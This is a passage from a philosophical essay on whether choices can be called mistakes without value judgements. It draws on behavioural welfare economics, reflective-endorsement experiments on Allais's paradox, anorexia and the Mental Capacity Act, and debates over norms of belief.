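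The method involves values in at least two places. First, the economist has to decide what belongs to an option and what is only a condition under which it is chosen. A man who orders lunch a week ahead may care only about what he eats, or he may also care about having ordered it himself. Bernheim accepts that no method can avoid this decision. He suggests asking people what they care about, but he also recommends ignoring the experience of choosing, because otherwise a planner would learn too little from their choices. That is a reason of convenience, and the man may still care about the experience. Second, Bernheim defers to people's informed choices partly because nobody else can feel what they feel, and partly because it is their life. The second reason is a liberal value. Someone who thinks welfare consists of pleasure could agree with Bernheim about every misunderstanding and still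 reject a ranking based on informed choices. So "she misunderstood her options" passes the content test, but facts alone do not support judging her welfare by her informed choices.

### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object more fundamentally that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has coherent preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, poor calculation and weak will. No economist believes that people are literally built this way. But purification can produce a single ranking only if people would choose consistently once their errors were gone, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that.

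They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may still have no settled view about how much health that enjoyment is worth. If so, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever is in front, so his choices may be as inconsistent as Joe's.

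A psychologist can explain both Joe's choice of cake and his choice of fruit by what catches his attention. Calling either choice an error would add nothing to that explanation.

Infante and colleagues also criticise a statistical form of purification that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments inconsistently. The doctor fits a model to those answers that allows for distorted weights on probabilities, then replaces the weights with the true probabilities and chooses accordingly. Allais's choices show why this is not a correction. The chance of winning at least $1 million is 100% with option A and 99% with B, and it is 11% with C and 10% with D. The difference is one percentage point in each pair, but people who choose A and D give more weight to the drop from certainty.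 The method treats them as if they had misjudged the chances, even though they have just been told the chances and could repeat them.

The doctor still has to act, and Infante and colleagues don't object if she adjusts the patient's answers to fit a model she can use, which they call regularisation. They object only if she claims to have discovered what the patient really wanted. They also accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as a household buying energy from one supplier when another sells exactly the same thing for less.

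### Replies to the critique

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends purification, a term that Infante and colleagues had taken from his 2012 book, and denies that it needs an inner agent. He argues that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these facts about the actual man show that fruit matters more to him than cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that Joe's regrets may also depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he reached the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he might regret not bringing more. Asking him which Joe is the real one would not help if his answer also depended on where he was.

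Whether Joe would regret both choices or only one depends on Joe, so Hausman could be right about some people. Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that researchers have found no neutral way to ask. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one but put a higher price on the other, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

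A defender of purification can also avoid assuming an inner agent by treating rationality as a relation between attitudes rather than a mental process. On this view, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit over cake, and intends to eat cake. His attitudes conflict, whatever psychological process produced them. He could make them consistent by dropping his intention to eat cake.

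But Joe could also do it by giving up the intention to stay healthy, which is a single change too. Defenders of this view respond by treating preferences as evidence of welfare and breaking ties with other evidence, such as the common belief that health is usually good for people. This is sensible in Joe's case, but it relies on a judgement about what is good for people to decide which of his attitudes was the mistake. The pension case would need the same kind of tie-break, and people agree far less about saving than about health.

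Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, accepts most of the critique but argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives it. She suggests that people start with desires for features of their options, such as taste, health and low cost, and combine them into an overall preference only when they have to choose. Those desires may be too vague to fix a single ranking. Two opposite choices can then both be reasonable ways of combining them, and an economist who ranks neither option higher has described the person correctly. If the user's desires for travel and for a comfortable old age are this vague, she has no true preference for the adviser to find.

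The method still lets an economist overrule people who choose bad means to their own ends, which worries Thoma. She asks why we should defer to people about what is good for them, even when they may be wrong, but not about means. The woman with the fruit boxes would presumably be glad to be corrected, but some people would rather decide for themselves, even if they make mistakes.

### Choosing between axioms

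Welfare economists have recently formalized this disagreement. They define a context, γ, as any feature of a choice that influences the person but that the theorist considers irrelevant to her welfare. *x* C_γ *y* means that she chooses *x* over *y* in context γ, and *x* ≻_γ *y* means that *x* is better for her in that context. The theorist can observe C but not ≻, so he needs a principle that links them. There are three main candidates.

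| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | *x* ≻_γ *y* only if *x* C_γ′ *y* for some γ′; and *x* ≻_γ *y* if *x* C_γ′ *y* for every γ′ | Nothing is better for her that she would never choose, and whatever she always chooses is better |
| Context-independent welfare | ≻_γ = ≻_γ′ for all γ and γ′ | What is good for her does not depend on the context |
| Consumer sovereignty | ≻_γ = C_γ for all γ | Whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context |

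If a person's choices never vary with context, individualism implies the other two views. Whatever she chooses in one context she also chooses in every other, so it is better for her in all of them. This is why economists could hold all three views for so long without noticing that they were separate.

The framing experiment shows that consumer sovereignty and context-independent welfare can conflict. A person may choose the sure programme, *s*, when the wording mentions lives saved, and the gamble, *g*, when it mentions deaths. Consumer sovereignty then implies *s* ≻_saved *g* and *g* ≻_deaths *s*. Context-independent welfare requires the two rankings to be the same, so *s* would have to be both better and worse than *g*. The theorist has to give up one of these axioms. Individualism does not help the theorist decide, because the person chooses each programme in some context, so either could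 be better.

If the theorist keeps sovereignty, he can't say that she made an error. She judges the sure programme better when she reads one page and worse when she reads the other. Sugden accepts such varying choices and proposes judging institutions by the opportunities they give people. If the theorist keeps context-independent welfare instead, at least one of her choices must be an error, but he can't tell which from the axiom alone. He needs a separate theory of error, such as characterization failure, in which the chooser misunderstands her options. But she may have understood both pages correctly. Bernheim and Rangel keep both axioms only by declining to rank options when her choices conflict.

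If a theorist combines the contexts as if each were a voter, Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting applies. When there are at least three options and each context can rank them in any order, no rule can always produce a consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must rank one option above another whenever every context does, it must compare two options only by how the contexts rank those two, and it must not let one context decide everything. Treating the calm, patient choice as the true one, whatever the other contexts favour, breaks the last condition.

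Under the second half of Individualism, a mistake that someone makes in every context counts as what is best for her. This is a reason to question Individualism, even though it may look too modest to reject. Kahneman once proposed measuring welfare by adding up pleasure and pain from moment to moment, and on that measure a life could be better for someone even though she would never choose it. The definition of a context also depends on the theorist's judgement that the wording is irrelevant. A participant who thought the wording mattered could reject that description of her choice before considering any axiom.

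The economists who set out these axioms conclude that theorists should state which values they rely on and what they count as an error. They would keep individualism and a weaker form of sovereignty that applies to people who know what is influencing them. Stating these values would not show that they are right, but it would let the user see whether an adviser called her spending a mistake because she misread the figures or because its designers prefer patience.

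The economists' rival criteria are axioms, so anyone can check that they conflict. Philosophers of medicine have rarely been able to state their disagreement this precisely. Kingma had to invent a rival to Boorse's theory to argue that his reference classes were a choice, and naturalists still dispute whether the facts favour Boorse's classes. Two economists could agree about everything a person would choose in every context and still disagree about what is good for her, and no further choice of hers could show which of them was right.

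## Error as what a person would reject on reflection

If nobody can tell from a user's choices which of them to count, she could decide for herself. On this proposal, a pattern of choice is a bias if she would disown it once she was calm and had the facts, and expresses a value if she would stand by it. She might review her pension figures in February, think about them for a week, and conclude that she does not want to spend the money on travel again. An adviser that then moved the money would be correcting her by her own standard, and would not need a view of how much a 35-year-old ought to save.

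Bernheim's method also relies on informed choices, but it does not settle which one counts when they conflict. A reflective criterion treats as an error any of the conflicting choices that the person takes back when asked.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt worked out such a criterion in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive a process he named cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would not. In this process, a person collects the available facts that bear on the desire, then repeatedly brings them to mind as vividly as she can, at moments when they could affect what she wants.

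Brandt expected this to work because people acquire many desires and fears by association, and new experience can weaken an association. Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four, and he has avoided all dogs since. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter critical of the theory, explains that the therapy trains people to distinguish things they lumped together as children. Whenever the man met a dog, he would remind himself how few dogs bite and look for signs that it was friendly or aggressive. Brandt would say his fear of friendly dogs had been irrational if it faded.

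Brandt thought four kinds of desire would often not survive cognitive psychotherapy. Some rest on false beliefs, some come from parents or teachers who taught a child to want things for no good reason, some generalise from an unusual experience, and some are exaggerated because the person once lacked what they wanted. A woman who grew up poor may go on saving long after she has enough, so the therapy could count against saving as well as spending.

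Brandt called the process "value-free reflection". The therapist may state facts and repeat them, but may not praise, blame, reward or rely on his own prestige. Brandt also ruled out tricks, because only the content of the facts may change what the person wants. A man who recited his multiplication tables whenever he thought of a martini might lose his taste for martinis, but the tables contain no information about martinis.

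This restriction excludes too little. A diner who vividly pictures what will happen to her dinner in her stomach may lose her appetite because of the content of a true belief, yet few people would conclude that her wish to eat was irrational. To exclude the facts about digestion from the therapy, Brandt would have to say that they are no reason to skip dinner, which is a judgement about what is worth caring about.

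A desire can also survive the therapy for the wrong reason. If the man's fear of dogs is so deep that no fact can shift it, it counts as rational under Brandt's definition. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the therapy separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, when Brandt needed to separate rational desires from irrational ones. If that is right, anyone who uses the therapy to identify mistakes needs an account of health, and philosophers of medicine do not agree on one.

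Another question in the same chapter is whether surviving the therapy makes a desire rational or only shows that it already was. If surviving makes it rational, then the stubborn fear is rational, and no further test could show otherwise. If surviving is only a sign, then something else makes desires rational, and we would need to know what that is before we could tell how reliable the sign is.

### Better-informed selves

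A person who had been through all this might no longer have the needs they started with. Someone who knows every street in Lisbon doesn't need a map, but a first-time visitor still might. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a fully informed version of someone would want his ordinary self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his ordinary self to want clear fluids.

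In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Unlike knowing more, which is a matter of fact, being "more the people we wished we were" depends on people's values.

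### Arguing with people about their choices

Researchers can't observe what a person would choose if fully informed, but they can observe what people do when they reconsider a choice. The best-known case is the statistician Leonard Savage. In Paris in 1952, Allais showed him gambles designed to challenge his rules of rational choice, and Savage chose as most people do, breaking one of his own rules. Later he set out the gambles as numbered tickets, which made the conflict plain. He then reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had corrected an error.

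Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems small to the man until he reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Savage took the second thought to be the right one. But the man knew both prices the first time, so he hadn't misunderstood anything. He could also conclude that he had been too reluctant to spend money on a radio.

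In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. Mongin (2019) describes how 29 people chose between the gambles, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. The argument defended Savage's rule to those who had broken it and Allais's position to those who had kept the rule. Most people in both groups stuck to their choices, and the argument for Allais was slightly more persuasive. Seventeen of the 29 chose as Allais recommended, though accounts differ over whether this was before or after they read the arguments.

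Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order, asking 39 other people to read and rate the arguments before choosing. The ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices clearly followed Savage. According to Mongin, Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion because they did not know how to reconcile the two experiments. Although both used the same gambles and arguments, an adviser relying on the first experiment would have treated Allais's choices as values, while one relying on the choices in the second might have treated them as mistakes.

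Other experiments were no clearer. Kenneth MacCrimmon found in 1968 that businesspeople moved towards the standard rules after he interviewed them, but they may have taken his explanations as advice. In 1979 he and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to choose between gambles and to rate a list of rules out of ten. Ten of them always followed the standard rules in problems like Allais's, yet on average these ten rated a rule that favours certainty higher.

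Economists have since repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück, who could win real money. At first, 60 of them broke Savage's rule and 87 followed it. The 60 then read an argument for the rule, and 32 of them began to follow it, while the 87 read an argument against it, and 33 of them stopped. So 65 people changed sides, although the number breaking the rule rose only from 60 to 61. Some may have changed for no reason, since people often answer the same question differently the second time. Nobody read both arguments, so the experiment cannot show where people would have ended up after hearing the whole debate.

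### Letting people choose their own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried not to argue for the rules of choice they tested. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. Under one rule, someone who picks black from black, grey and white must also pick black when only black and grey are available. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a choice made by the rule or to choose for themselves, and their winnings could depend on the decision. Participants also saw the opposite of each rule, which showed how many of them would accept any rule an experimenter gave them.

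The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because earlier participants had broken the rules on them. Finally, the participants saw each case where they had broken a rule they had accepted. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

On average, about 85% accepted each standard rule and about 10% accepted its opposite. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. They broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what people did about the conflicts, both in this experiment and in a shorter online one with 500 people. The online experiment tested only independence, the rule that Allais's choices break. Under this rule, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion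 must not change which of the two a person prefers.

| Rule that people had accepted and broken | Conflicts | Left unchanged | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Opposites of those rules, laboratory | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

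Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The comparison with the opposite rules supports this interpretation in the laboratory, where people were much readier to give up an absurd rule than a standard one. But online, people who had accepted the opposite of independence were just as likely to change their choices to fit it. They may have been willing to follow whatever rule they had ticked. People who did worse than average on a test of careful thinking also changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. If thinking harder led people to accept independence, we would expect the opposite pattern.

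Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data so that people who had broken many rules would not dominate the result. They found that people were reliably more willing to revise their choices to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two of six rules, the one about black, grey and white and the one against circular preferences. They then tested the first of these online with 451 people. Among those who had accepted the rule and broken it, the average revision rate was 21%, compared with 7% for its opposite. The original laboratory figures had been 71% and 17%.

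In the new experiment, 78% accepted the rule but 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Many of them probably did not understand what they were agreeing to. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people recognise their mistakes only when a rule is simple enough. If so, we cannot tell from an unchanged choice whether someone considered the rule and rejected it or did not see how it applied.

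Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, worried that absurd rules made the standard ones look better by comparison, so they tested four standard rules without their opposites. They let everyone revisit all their choices, and they tried to choose lotteries that would give people a reason to break the rules.

| Chance | First lottery pays | Second lottery pays |
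|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. By the standard rule, the first is better. But someone who chooses it has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that she could have had €30, and she may accept a slightly smaller chance of €9 to avoid that. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

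Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later changed her choices and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and did not endorse it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify about half of the participants, and 52% of these broke at least one rule intentionally.

These results do not contradict those from Ohio, because the rules, lotteries and ways of counting were different. They show that people sometimes take back a choice when nobody has told them it was wrong, which gives an adviser a good reason to treat the original choice as a slip. But what people take back also depends on which arguments they read, which other rules they see and whether a table draws attention to regret. The lotteries were also worth only a few euros, so a student who changes her mind about one has not reconsidered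 what she wants from her life.

### Who decides what good reflection is

Defenders of reflection could answer that these were poor conditions for it, and that people with more time and better explanations would agree more. They may be right, but someone would then have to say what makes conditions better.

We know that people do sums more accurately when they are rested, sober and unhurried, because we can check their answers. This makes those conditions for reflection easy to justify, though we cannot check in the same way whether tired people want the wrong things. Calm is harder to justify. The user may care more about her old age when calmly reading a table of figures, and more about travel when a friend's photographs have excited her. The woman who pays for mosquito nets might give less if she always considered the matter calmly, and she might think that calm people fail to take in what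 a child's death means.

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a person could reflect in many different ways, that each could change her a great deal, and that they may lead her to different values. One future version of her might spend a thousand years reading philosophy and another might spend them living in every country on earth, and each might think the other had lost sight of what matters. She could ask which kind of reflection she would endorse on reflection, but the answer might again depend on how she reflected. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person may have to decide what to value, because no idealised self can do it for her.

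An adviser could respond by acting only where all the versions agree. They would all accept the right total for her savings, and if they disagreed about travel, the adviser would not call either choice a mistake. This policy is sensible, but it still needs a list of acceptable ways to reflect. If the list includes ten years in a cult, the versions may agree about very little. The adviser could exclude the cult for making people believe falsehoods, which relies on a standard of truth. But excluding a silent monastery that teaches no falsehoods would rely on someone's view of a good life.

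### Why an imaginary self should have authority

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asked why hypothetical responses should count. We read a thermometer in the shade because the air has a temperature independent of the reading, and direct sunlight makes the reading inaccurate. Similarly, it would make sense to consult someone's informed desires if some things were good for her independently of what she wanted, and information helped her to detect them. But many people who appeal to informed desires do so because they think nothing is good for a person independently of what she wants. Enoch argues that they have no such reason to prefer the desires she would have if informed to the ones she has.

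David Sobel replied in 2009 that a desire is for something as it really is, and information helps a person see what that is. Lonnie wants milk because he expects it to make him feel better, so telling him about his dehydration helps him get what he was after. This is a good answer for information, but it doesn't explain why the user should defer to a cleverer, calmer or more imaginative version of herself if she already knows what a pension and a holiday are like.

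She may want to live as that version of herself would advise. If so, the advice matters because of something she wants now, which answers Enoch's question for her. Someone else might not care what they would think after a thousand years of reading.

### Preferences about preferences

People have views about their own desires without imagining an ideal self. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted two drug addicts, one who hates his craving and one who is happy with it. Both take the drug, but only the first acts against what he wants to want. Stuart Armstrong showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes. He has since proposed that an AI should use people's preferences about their own preferences to help tell the two apart.

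He begins with preferences that vary. Someone who says he wants a certain amount of company each week may be making an error, because he ought to want either company or solitude. Or he may really want that amount, or want it only as a means to something else, such as feeling connected to people. An observer who always chose the first reading would leave people with no preferences, and one who always chose the second would treat every passing mood as a value. One who always chose the third might take away someone's friends and give him a drug that made him feel connected.

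Armstrong argues that whether an inconsistency is a bias or a real value has to be decided by the person's attitudes to his own preferences. Someone's favourite film may depend on his mood, and he may want his moods to keep changing, although he would like to be rid of the worst of them. Making his taste in films consistent would then remove something he wants to keep. Someone who wants to be in Berkeley at night, in San Francisco during working hours and in San Jose at weekends spends time and money travelling in a circle, but does not regard this as a mistake.

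This improves on a rule of consistency alone, because the person decides which inconsistencies matter. But preferences about preferences can go wrong in the same ways as other preferences. In 1952 a gay man might sincerely have wished to be heterosexual because everyone he respected had told him that he was ill. An AI that gave his wish priority would have treated his love for another man as the bias. It could have asked whether he endorsed the wish, but he might well have said yes. The user may wish in January that she cared less about travel, and in the spring that she worried less about old age. Armstrong accepts that someone must choose how to weigh a preference against a preference about it.

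### Anorexia and pathological values

Anorexia nervosa is a hard case for every version of the proposal. People with the condition restrict what they eat until they are dangerously thin, and some die. Some regret this when they think calmly about it, and for them reflection identifies the mistake. Others say on reflection that being thin matters more to them than staying alive.

In work published in 2003, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten female anorexia patients aged 13 to 21, and parents of patients. They gave the patients a standard test of competence to make treatment decisions, which assesses whether a person understands the facts, sees that they apply to her, reasons about them and can state a choice. Most of the patients did well, but some said that the risk of death had not troubled them much compared with gaining weight. Some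 also described anorexia as part of who they were, and one said she could not let anyone remove it by magic because it had become her identity.

Tan and her colleagues suggested that the difficulty was in what these patients valued, and proposed the term "pathological values" for values that come from a mental disorder. A defender of the standard test might reply that some patients do get a fact wrong, because they can recite the death rate but don't believe it applies to them. This is probably true of some patients, and a doctor can correct them on the facts. But this reply doesn't cover a patient who believes she may die and accepts it.

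The word "pathological" also needs explaining. If it means only that a disorder caused the value, the journalist's love of fine food after his stroke is pathological too, yet nobody wanted to cure him of it. The obvious difference is that anorexia does terrible harm, which is an excellent reason to treat the two cases differently, but it is a value judgement that the patient does not share.

One alternative is to wait for her to recover. Tan and her colleagues later interviewed 29 young women with current or past anorexia and found broad agreement that doctors should treat patients against their will when necessary to save their lives. Many people would trust this judgement more than one made at the height of the illness. Starvation affects how people think, so a doctor could also require a patient to regain weight before her reflection counts. If her memory and arithmetic improve as she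 eats, he has a factual reason for the requirement. But a patient who already reasons well by every such measure can object that the doctor is changing her values before consulting her. The marathon runner who became a gourmand lost interest in fine food after radiosurgery, but that does not show that his earlier passion was a mistake.

### The legal test of capacity

Courts in England and Wales decide such cases under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which requires them to presume that a person can make her own decisions. They may not treat her as unable to decide "merely because" her decision is unwise. Parliament thus tried to separate how someone decides from what she decides, much as a value-free criterion of error would.

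Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if she cannot make a particular decision at the time because of an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. She is unable to make the decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Like Wakefield's definition of disorder, the test requires something to have gone wrong inside her, but it also requires that she be unable to decide, while his definition requires harm.

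Doctors can often check three of the four abilities without judging the decision. They can ask a patient to explain what will happen if she does not eat, ask again an hour later, and see whether she can tell them what she wants. Checking whether she can use or weigh the information is harder. A patient who understands that she will die without food and still refuses it may be unable to take her death into account, or she may have considered it and cared more about not gaining weight.

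In 2012 a judge, Peter Jackson, allowed doctors to force-feed a 32-year-old woman known as E, who had severe anorexia and was refusing to eat. He found that her fear of gaining weight made her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating, since avoiding calories had become "the card that trumps all others". He also acknowledged that a person with severe anorexia may be in a Catch-22, because her decision not to eat proves that she cannot decide.

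Another judge reached a different result in 2015. A woman known as C had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt and refused the dialysis that would probably have saved her. She did not want to grow old, poor and unattractive, and felt she had lost her "sparkle". The judge accepted that many people would think her decision unwise, but held that she had capacity, because a person can assess information by her own values and give some of it no weight.

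Both women understood that refusing treatment would probably kill them, and each put something ahead of her life that most people would not. The judges could reply that the women differed in fact, because E had a compulsion and C did not. That reply is fair if E would have eaten but for a fear she could not overcome, and some patients do say that they want to eat and can't. But one consideration also outweighs all others for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion and accepts that he will die, and courts do not usually infer that he cannot weigh his options. When a patient endorses her fear, an assessor needs some way to tell a compulsion from a commitment. The philosopher Natalie Banner argued in 2012 that assessors cannot apply this part of the test without judging whether a person's reasons make sense. If she is right, the Act still protects many unwise decisions, but assessors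 rely on values to decide which ones.

### Where reflection leaves the adviser

A simple version of the reflective criterion passes the content test. "She took back her choice after reading the figures" contains no value terms, and an experimenter can count how often this happens. More ambitious versions do less well because they use terms such as "relevant" facts and "ideal" conditions, which are hard to define without a view of what should influence a person's choice.

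Choosing which procedure counts as reflection is a bigger problem. Facts can show that people reject their choices in Allais's problem under one procedure and keep them under another, but that doesn't establish which procedure reveals what they want. Anyone who prefers Savage's lottery-ticket version because it makes the right comparison clear has already decided which comparison is right.

The criterion classifies the donor, the journalist and the false sum correctly, but anorexia is a serious problem for it. If a patient endorses starvation on reflection, the criterion implies that she is making no mistake. The only way to avoid this is to add a condition whose purpose is to exclude her.

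The criterion is strongest in explaining what gives an adviser the authority to correct someone. If the user looks at three years of bank statements and says that she does not want another spring like the last one, the adviser has a reason to act that no fact about her ancestors or other women of 35 could provide. The reason is weaker if the adviser only predicts that she would say this after a century of thought.

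An adviser can do better by asking a person to reflect than by imagining what she would conclude. But the adviser also has to choose what she reads first, and that choice may affect her conclusion. In the Osnabrück experiment, more than a third of the people who read a single argument changed sides, whichever argument they read.

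## The argument that no value-free criterion exists

To compare a user with other people, someone has to choose a reference class, and to ask her to reflect, someone has to choose what she reads first. The facts don't settle either choice. A naturalist could blame these particular criteria and keep looking for a better one. New candidates still appear, such as the proposal in Hundertmark's *What Health Is* (2026) that an organism is healthy if it has the abilities it would have with all its evolved functions in full working order. But Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease cannot be grounded*, sees hardly any progress towards agreement on how to define health and disease.

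If a general argument could show that no value-free criterion exists, searching for one would be pointless, because the argument would also rule out criteria nobody has thought of yet. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To call a judgement or choice an error is to measure it against a standard.
2. Several standards are compatible with all the facts about a person.
3. Facts alone do not determine which of these standards is the right one.
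4. So anyone who calls something an error relies on values to choose the standard.

The user's spring spending is an error if it is judged by her January plan, but the plan is the error if it is judged by what she wants in the spring. An adviser could know everything about her habits and still have to choose between these standards. On this argument, the adviser would need a view about how she should live to make that choice.

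### Whether every error needs a standard

A scientist can describe a tendency without comparing it with a standard, as in Johnson's neutral account of bias. Humans interpret what they see as if light came from above, and Johnson points out that deep-sea creatures lit from below would do the opposite. This only describes two ways of seeing, but to say that someone has misread a picture, the scientist has to compare what that person sees with what is on the page.

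Elqayam and Evans hoped that psychologists could study thinking without judging it by norms. *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), a commentary on their article, objects that reasoning is a competence and that competence is a normative concept. For example, a teacher who says that a child is doing long division, and not just writing digits in columns, already has some idea of what a correct answer would be.

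The premise that errors need standards therefore looks safe. But it doesn't bring in values by itself, because the child's standard is arithmetic.

### Whether belief comes with its own standard

We may not have a choice of standards when we judge beliefs. The user makes no mistake if she imagines that she has £200,000 in her pension when she has £18,000, but she does if she believes it. Many philosophers conclude that belief by its nature "aims at truth", a phrase Bernard Williams introduced in 1973. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains that, on this view, a state of mind that did not aim at truth would not be a belief. It might be a supposition or a daydream. If this view is right, truth is the standard for beliefs without anyone having to choose it.

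The way people decide what to believe supports this view. Suppose someone offers the user a large reward for believing that it is not sunny today. She may wish she could believe it, but the reward does not help her decide whether it is sunny. Nishi Shah and David Velleman argue that when we ask ourselves whether to believe something, we settle the question by asking whether it is true. Shah argues that this is compatible with wishful thinking, because other influences can affect our beliefs only when we are not deliberating about them.

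Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, accepts that beliefs have the biological function of matching the world but denies that we therefore ought to believe only what is true. He thinks "incorrect belief" just means "false belief". In his view, a false belief is bad only when the truth has some moral, personal or aesthetic value, so there is nothing wrong with being mistaken about the number of blades of grass on his lawn. He compares this with chess, where moving the queen may be your best move, but it does not follow that you ought to make it if you don't care about winning and your opponent would be badly upset to lose.

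Papineau's hardest example is John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, does not take the simple test for it, and mistakenly believes he is healthy. Knowing the truth would only distress him and would not change how anyone else acts. Papineau concludes that John has done nothing wrong.

Even if Papineau is right, John's belief is false, and the test would show this whatever anyone valued. Only whether he should take the test depends on values. Papineau's argument weakens the claim that people ought to believe what is true, but it does not provide a rival standard for whether a belief is mistaken. Papineau also grants, for the sake of argument, that people can't help responding to the evidence they have. If so, John will stop believing that he is healthy once he reads the result.

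Besides truth, the other serious candidate for a standard of belief is fit with the evidence. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that this is the genuine norm and that truth is only the goal. Its example is people who once thought that the sun went round the earth, who were wrong but had fitted their beliefs to their evidence. But an adviser can use truth to judge the belief and evidence to judge the reasoning, and neither requires a view about what is good for the person.

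Desires seem to have no standard of this kind, but some philosophers hold that to want something is to see it as good in some way. If they are right, desires have a built-in standard too, but nobody could apply it without judging what is good.

### Whether facts could choose the standard

Reductive naturalists in ethics reject the premise that we cannot choose a criterion on facts alone. They think what is good for a person is an ordinary fact about her, much as water is H2O. For a hedonist, it is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. For Railton, it is what a fully informed version of her would want her to want. *Of Goodness and Healthiness* takes health as a model for goodness and argues that we can be as confident that healthiness is real as we are that life is real.

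Even if hedonism is true, it does not give a researcher a value-free criterion for mistakes. The user's spending would be a mistake if it left her with less pleasure over her whole life, and the researcher could in principle find out whether it did. The facts would also determine that pleasure is the right standard. But to use that standard, the researcher would have to judge that pleasure is what is good for people, and that judgement is evaluative as well as factual.

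She would also have to decide which naturalist is right. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that being pleasant and being good cannot be the same, because we can know that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Naturalists have a good reply, which is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though they are the same. But chemists settled that question by experiment, while a hedonist and a follower of Railton could agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about what is good for the user.

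A more modest reply is that facts can support a value judgement without proving it. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that evidence does not logically entail scientific theories either. Developmental psychologists believe attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions. This evidence clearly improved their view of what is good for children, but it could do so only because they already thought some of the effects they saw were bad. Alexandrova accepts this and describes such judgements as resting partly on facts and partly on earlier value judgements.

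The argument's conclusion also doesn't follow from its last premise, because even if facts don't determine the standard, something other than values could. A committee could choose the standard by drawing lots. It could also choose one standard over another because it is simpler or explains more, as scientists often do with theories. Philosophers call these preferences cognitive values, but they involve no view about how anyone should live.

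To close the gap, a defender of the argument has to ask what the standard is for. An adviser needs a standard that gives the user some reason to change. If patience were chosen as the standard by lot, she would have no reason to spend less. Choosing a criterion for its simplicity wouldn't give her one either, since "all spending is an error" is very simple. It is hard to see how the adviser could find a suitable standard without considering what matters to her or what is good for her. The conclusion that no value-free criterion exists is therefore much more plausible for criteria that have to pass the authority test than for criteria that only have to sort choices into two groups.

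### Whether the argument proves too much

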